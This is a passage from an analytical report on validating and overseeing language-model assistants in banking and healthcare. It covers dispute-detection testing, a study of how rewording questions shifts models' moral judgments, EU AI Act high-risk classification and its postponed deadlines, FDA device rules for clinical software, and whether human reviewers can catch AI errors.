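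Banks often learn the right answer without paying an expert, which is a big advantage over medical services. A customer whose dispute the assistant missed may phone a week later, and the bank can trace that call back to the earlier chat. Supervisors recommend this kind of comparison with outcomes. The bank also has a large supply of past disputes in customers' own words. If the large model misses none, the small model breaks even at five misses a month, or 0.25% of disputes. To show with 95% confidence that the small model's miss rate is lower than that, the bank needs to test it on about 1,200 disputes without a miss. The bank receives that many in under three weeks.

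Some customers give up without phoning, though, so the bank also has to look for disputes they didn't pursue. If the model misses 20 a month, only about one in 4,900 of the remaining conversations contains a missed dispute, so a random sample would probably include few or none. Employees should instead read conversations in which a customer asked about a particular payment and the assistant didn't open a case.

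### When rewording the question changes the answer

The CFPB worried that a chatbot might not recognize a dispute phrased in unfamiliar words. A related risk is that a language model may identify the topic correctly but give a different judgment when the customer rephrases the question.

Elkins and Chun (2026) tested this in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, using 16 models and 14 moral dilemmas, two from each of seven sectors. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter and has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree with a proposal such as "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". Two other versions also mentioned saving the daughter. Elkins and Chun counted disagreement with "should not" as support for the action, then subtracted the lowest level of support across the four versions from the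 highest. A model whose apparent support for robbery ranges from 20% to 90% scores 0.70.

Financial dilemmas averaged 0.65, legal ones 0.45 and medical ones 0.36, so the financial judgments were almost twice as sensitive to wording as the medical ones. But the two financial dilemmas were about robbing the store and withholding taxes in protest, neither of which a bank's assistant is likely to face. Elkins and Chun call the difference exploratory, and with only two dilemmas per sector, one odd dilemma can produce much of it.

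The results for the smallest models also look worse than they are. Four open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters appeared to support the action 24% of the time when the proposal was worded with "should" and 77% when it was worded with "should not", so they disagreed with about three-quarters of the proposals either way. That is a serious inconsistency, but it isn't the same as recommending robbery. People who read a sample of answers from all the models found that 38% of those counted as support didn't support the action. In 13% of the sample, the model's explanation contradicted its decision, so a bank employee who read only the explanation would misunderstand the decision.

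Model size didn't reliably predict scores, where lower is better. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71, worse than the larger Sonnet 4.5 at 0.42, but GPT-5 mini scored 0.33, slightly better than GPT-5.2 at 0.37.

Elkins and Chun propose limits for each sector, based on these scores:

| Sector | Model may act alone | Human review of judgments in high-risk areas | Human confirms every judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
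| Medicine, education, science | Below 0.20 | 0.20–0.49 | 0.50 or more |
| Law | Below 0.15 | 0.15–0.39 | 0.40 or more |
| Finance, business, military | Below 0.10 | 0.10–0.34 | 0.35 or more |

None of the 16 models had an overall score below 0.10, so none would qualify to act alone in finance, though Gemini 3 Flash would after a correction for random variation. Elkins and Chun warn that the limits are not validated. They based the basic limits on gaps between the particular models they tested, and made the ones for finance stricter because of a difference between sectors found in an exploratory analysis. Before any regulator used the limits, someone would have to work out the harm from each kind of error and test the limits on new data.

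A bank would do better to borrow the method than the limits. It could reword its test disputes in several ways, such as "What is this payment?" and "This payment isn't mine, is it?", and count how often the assistant's response changes. For questions that require judgment, it could send the small model two wordings of the question and pass the case to an employee if the answers conflict. Elkins and Chun recommend a similar check but say they haven't tested whether it helps. A second answer from Haiku costs only a fortieth of a cent.

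### Models that change every month

A bank might object that these procedures are too slow. If validation takes three months and the model changes every month, the bank will always be approving a model it no longer uses. The agencies gave a similar reason for leaving generative AI out of their guidance. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) argued that standard validation techniques can't be applied to AI models and that evaluations, which test a model's answers on set tasks, suit them better.

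Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, replied that banks still have to manage the risks even if the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that examiners already have some of the tools they need. Under the model-risk guidance, the Federal Reserve expects the timing of validation to vary with how often a model changes. It also accepts that a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete, provided the bank considers controls such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

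Most of the slow work also depends on the task rather than the model. The bank has to decide what the assistant may do, collect old disputes and agree on limits, but it can reuse all of this when the model changes. Running 1,200 disputes and 1,000 other marked questions through a new version of Haiku would cost about 55 cents. If the answers to 5% of the 1,000 other questions changed in substance, an employee could read those 50 answers in about ten hours, at 12 minutes each, which is easily fast enough for a monthly update.

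Nor does a bank have to accept every update. It can choose a fixed version and change it twice a year, rerunning the tests in between to catch serving faults like Anthropic's. It remains responsible for validating a rented model even if the vendor won't reveal how it works. (The agencies are also revising their guidance on vendors, and the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) shows that the proposal was still open for comment in November.)

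The objection is harder to answer for faults that no existing test covers, because those may appear only after weeks of real use. The bank could use the sorting again here, letting a new model answer balance questions as soon as it passed the automatic tests while the old model kept screening for disputes and hardship requests for another month.

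## The EU AI Act and US medical device rules: when oversight is mandatory

The OCC's framework lets a bank decide which of its chatbot's answers need human oversight, but in some fields legislators have already made that decision. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. In the United States, makers of some health software need authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell it. Whether either law applies depends mainly on what the maker says the product is for, not on the model's size, so a patient could get the same bad answer from two services and have legal protection with only one of them.

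### Which systems the EU counts as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a regulated product that needs an outside assessment before sale, or a safety component of one. Or its purpose may appear in the Act's Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas. artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the wording of the list. These are the uses closest to medicine, law and finance, with examples that probably fall just outside:

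| High-risk | Probably not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Judging a person's creditworthiness | Detecting financial fraud, or rating a company from its accounts |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance | Doing the same for car or home insurance |
| Sorting emergency calls, dispatching ambulances, emergency patient triage | Giving general health information |
| Helping a court research and apply the law | Helping a tenant prepare for court |
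| Deciding who is eligible for a public health service | Finding people who may need preventive care, without deciding eligibility |
| Medical devices that need an outside assessment | Software with no medical purpose |

The European Commission would count an AI that checks whether a woman qualifies for a mammogram as high-risk. It would not count an AI that only looks for people who need preventive care, although that system could do more harm by overlooking someone.

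Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which aren't binding, an operator can't take a system off the high-risk list by adding a human reviewer, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. Splitting the work among several models doesn't change the classification either. If a router, a small model and a large model jointly influence a loan decision, they count as one system.

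The Act exempts Annex III systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. A small model that sorts applications by type might qualify, but one that ranks them would not. A system that profiles people never qualifies. Credit scoring is a form of profiling because it evaluates a person's economic situation, so the exemption will rarely help a lender.

### Three assistants near the line

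A general health chatbot is the hardest case. Under EU device law, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an outside assessment, which would make it high-risk under the AI Act. A maker can avoid this by offering only general information. But the European Commission says a disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising or examples promote medical use. The maker of a chatbot that invites people to upload test results and asks about symptoms would have trouble claiming it has no medical purpose.

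Under the Commission's draft, if a maker presents its product as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the product counts as intended for those uses too. Read literally, this could make many general chatbots high-risk.

A consumer legal assistant is probably outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that courts use, or that others use on their behalf, and similar systems for settling disputes out of court, but not advice to the people in the dispute. An EU version of Garfield would therefore avoid the high-risk rules as long as it only prepared claims for creditors.

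A bank's help assistant is outside the high-risk category too if it only answers questions about balances and card disputes. But William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that a broad system with a high-risk function is high-risk as a whole. If the assistant also estimates whether a customer would qualify for a loan, its maker must either meet the high-risk requirements for the entire assistant or build the loan feature as a genuinely separate system.

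### What the oversight rules require

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output, reject an answer and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. How much oversight the system needs depends on its risks, how independently it operates and the context in which it is used.

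The Act's oversight requirement doesn't mean that a person must read every answer. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data. A triage service with 10,000 conversations a day could argue that a trained team with live alerts and a stop button is enough. Many services would be tempted to make this argument, because having physicians read all 10,000 conversations would take 2,000 hours a day under the staffing assumptions used earlier.

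Article 26 covers the deployer, the organization that uses the system, such as a hospital or a lender. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system, report serious incidents and suspend use if it has reason to think the system is dangerous. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months. For banks, following the governance rules in financial law can satisfy the monitoring duty. A patient who uses an app at home isn't a deployer and doesn't have these duties.

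Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", but the Act doesn't set an acceptance threshold or a maximum error rate. The provider has to state the system's accuracy in its instructions. This makes it harder to switch to a smaller model without notice, because the new model may not match the published figure.

### When a new model needs a new EU assessment

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose. Moving a triage assistant to a smaller model doesn't change its purpose, so whether the move is a substantial modification usually depends on whether it affects compliance.

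CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) considers a similar case, in which a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment tool and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. Whether this is a substantial modification depends partly on whether the original assessment anticipated such an update. CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, recommends that the Commission publish examples of changes that count as substantial modifications and changes that don't.

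Fine-tuning and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can also change a system's risks. Changing a safety threshold or human oversight can do the same. A provider may therefore need a new assessment if it lowers the score needed to release an answer or cuts physician review from all cases to 5%, even if the model stays the same.

Under Recital 128 of the Act, automatic changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as a substantial modification if the provider defined them in advance and included them in the assessment. SOMA, which fine-tunes its small model during each conversation, would need this exception. Its provider would have to specify how far the model may change. SOMA's acceptance gate has only a weak statistical guarantee, which would be poor evidence that the model stays within that limit.

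The amount of work depends on the kind of system. For credit scoring and the other listed uses except biometrics, the provider normally does the assessment itself. High-risk medical devices generally need an independent assessor, called a notified body. CERRE points out that EU product guidance lets a provider reuse tests of anything the modification didn't affect. This may save little work when the language model is replaced, because every answer then comes from different software.

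If a hospital replaces the model and the change is substantial, the hospital becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must help by sharing documentation and known weaknesses. A company that turns a general chatbot into a loan-screening tool also becomes a provider, but the chatbot's maker doesn't have to help if it clearly ruled out such a change.

Assessing each system separately can also miss problems in how they interact. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI to rate patients' risk before surgery and another to monitor them afterwards, with looser alarms for those rated low-risk. A planned update to the first system may be acceptable on its own but make the second system's alarms less reliable. A small model that rates urgency could cause the same problem if other software depends on its ratings.

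### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

As of early December 2026, none of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| December 2, 2027 (originally August 2026) | Rules for uses on the Annex III list, such as credit scoring and emergency triage |
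| August 2, 2028 (originally August 2027) | Rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines and only one published standard for high-risk systems. Since August 2026, though, providers have had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. They don't have to say which model is answering.

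The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. An AI that only offers non-safety assistance, such as explaining how to change the language on an insulin pump, no longer qualifies unless a fault in it would endanger the patient. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where equivalent rules in product law can replace parts of the Act, which could reduce device makers' duties.

Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities have only until 2030 to comply. This gives operators a reason to switch to small models before the deadline. A lender that moves its credit scorer to a small model in November 2027 could keep using it unchanged without complying, while one that switches in January 2028 might have to meet all the high-risk requirements. After the deadline, the lender that moved early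 would also have a reason not to replace its small model with a safer one, because the change could end its exemption.

### When health advice is a medical device in the United States

In the United States, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress exempted some software for clinicians in 2016. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes how the FDA revised its interpretation of the exemption on January 6, 2026. To qualify, software has to meet four conditions:

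1. It doesn't analyze medical images or signals.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation independently and doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

A chatbot for patients fails the third condition. Decision support for patients and caregivers therefore generally counts as a device, according to the CITI Program, a provider of research training. But the FDA generally doesn't apply its device rules to low-risk wellness products, such as an app that gives advice about sleep. A general assistant can also fall outside the rules if its maker doesn't intend it for medical use. As in the EU, the woman with the swollen calf would have more protection if she typed her symptoms into a product sold as a symptom checker than into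 a general assistant.

National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that, under the 2026 revision, the FDA will be more lenient with some clinicians' software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. Software for time-critical decisions remains a device, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, partly because clinicians in a hurry may rely on it too much. A model that warns an emergency doctor about a possible blood clot would therefore still need to meet device requirements.

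The FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for revisions of this size. They also note that the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation. The guidance describes how the FDA currently interprets the law and isn't legally enforceable.

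Utah's agreement with Doctronic waives state rules but can't waive federal ones. As long as a physician approves every renewal before release, Doctronic has some basis for arguing that its software only supports a professional. That argument would be much weaker in phase three, when most patients would get renewals that no physician had seen.

### Moving a cleared triage assistant to a smaller model

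Many devices reach the US market through FDA clearance, which requires the maker to show that its device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. The maker has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, federal law has also let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes future changes, explains how the maker will test them and assesses their risks. If a later change follows the plan, the maker doesn't need a new application.

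Suppose a cleared assistant tells patients whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor that day or wait, and handles 10,000 conversations a day on a large model. At the Fable and Haiku prices used earlier, moving to the small model would save about $198 a day, or $72,000 a year.

If the company's plan covers only retraining the existing model, replacing that model falls outside the plan. The company would almost certainly need a new application, since the change could affect every recommendation. If the plan does cover replacement, it needs to include a specific test. For example, clinicians could mark 773 emergency cases, including some in which the danger sign comes late, and the new model would pass if it missed no more than three. Passing would show with 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than 1% of such emergencies. At $20 a case, the marking would cost $15,460, which the company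 would recover in under three months.

If the small model missed five of the 773 cases, it would fail. Its observed miss rate would be only 0.65%, but the true rate could be as high as about 1.4%. The company would then have to keep the large model, improve the small one or apply to the FDA with better evidence.

Passing the test wouldn't necessarily justify switching to the small model. Suppose the large model misses 0.2% of emergencies and the small one misses 0.4%. The small model has about a 63% chance of passing. If 1% of conversations are emergencies, the service handles 100 emergencies a day, and the small model misses one more than the large model every five days. The company saves about $990 in that time. The plan would permit this trade, though it is hard to defend. Under a better plan, the company would also run the large model on the same cases and reject the small model if it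 missed emergencies that the large one caught, unless there was a safe way to escalate them.

In the EU, a provider could describe the same replacement and test in its first assessment, so that a replacement that passed the test wouldn't count as a substantial modification. The AI Act's rules for devices start in August 2028, or possibly in December 2027 if the assistant also counts as emergency patient triage. EU device law already applies, so the company may have to involve its notified body before changing the model.

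### Classifying the product or the conversation

The same mistake can do more harm in a system that the EU AI Act doesn't class as high-risk than in one that it does. An AI that researches the law for a judge and proposes how to apply it to a case is high-risk under the Act. A judge who asks it how long a defendant has to respond to a claim may already know the answer and ignore a mistake. A tenant who asks a consumer legal assistant the same question may be told "about a month", miss the deadline and lose their home. That assistant is probably not high-risk, in which case the Act doesn't require anyone to oversee it.

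Under the Commission's approach, a provider decides which rules apply based on the system's intended purpose, which it knows before selling the system. An inspector can check that decision against advertisements and instructions without reading people's private consultations. The approach also exempts most AI systems, which do little harm, from the requirements. A law that classified each conversation by its actual risk would cover the tenant but not the judge, but a provider couldn't tell before the sale which rules applied.

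A conversation-based law would also depend on software to recognize the dangerous conversations. If a detector missed one in five, the people in those conversations would get neither the right answer nor the legal protection. An operator could also reduce its legal duties by using a worse detector. Categories are therefore a sensible legal minimum, but a poor guide to where an operator should put its reviewers. Sorting questions by their consequences, as in the bank example, is a better way to decide that.

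It can be harder than it looks to tell when a use becomes high-risk. CERRE gives the example of recruiters who use a general assistant to summarize applications and sometimes compare candidates. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly delayed those demands. She has a point about the delay, which left most of the duties in place. But the tenant's case suggests that the Act also demands too little of some services outside the high-risk list.

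### Can a person provide the oversight the law relies on?

The EU requires human reviewers for high-risk systems, and having a reviewer doesn't make a system any less high-risk. In the United States, however, software can fall outside device regulation if a clinician is able to review its recommendations. The American approach therefore depends more on clinicians noticing errors, but the trials described earlier found that trained physicians often follow wrong advice. Written explanations may not help much either, since Elkins and Chun found that some models gave explanations that contradicted their decisions.

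Ben Green made a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after reviewing 41 such policies. He argued that people often cannot provide the oversight expected of them, and that requiring it can make a faulty system look acceptable. He proposed that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and show that the planned oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm.

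The objection would be stronger if the EU Act relied on oversight alone, but the Act also requires testing, risk management, records and monitoring after release. A person with a stop button can also still limit the damage from an obvious failure. But Article 14 mostly concerns whether people can intervene, and a reviewer with every power it lists can still miss two errors out of three. Regulators could ask providers to test their reviewers with planted errors and report how many the reviewers catch. A poor result would show that the service needs a different safeguard.
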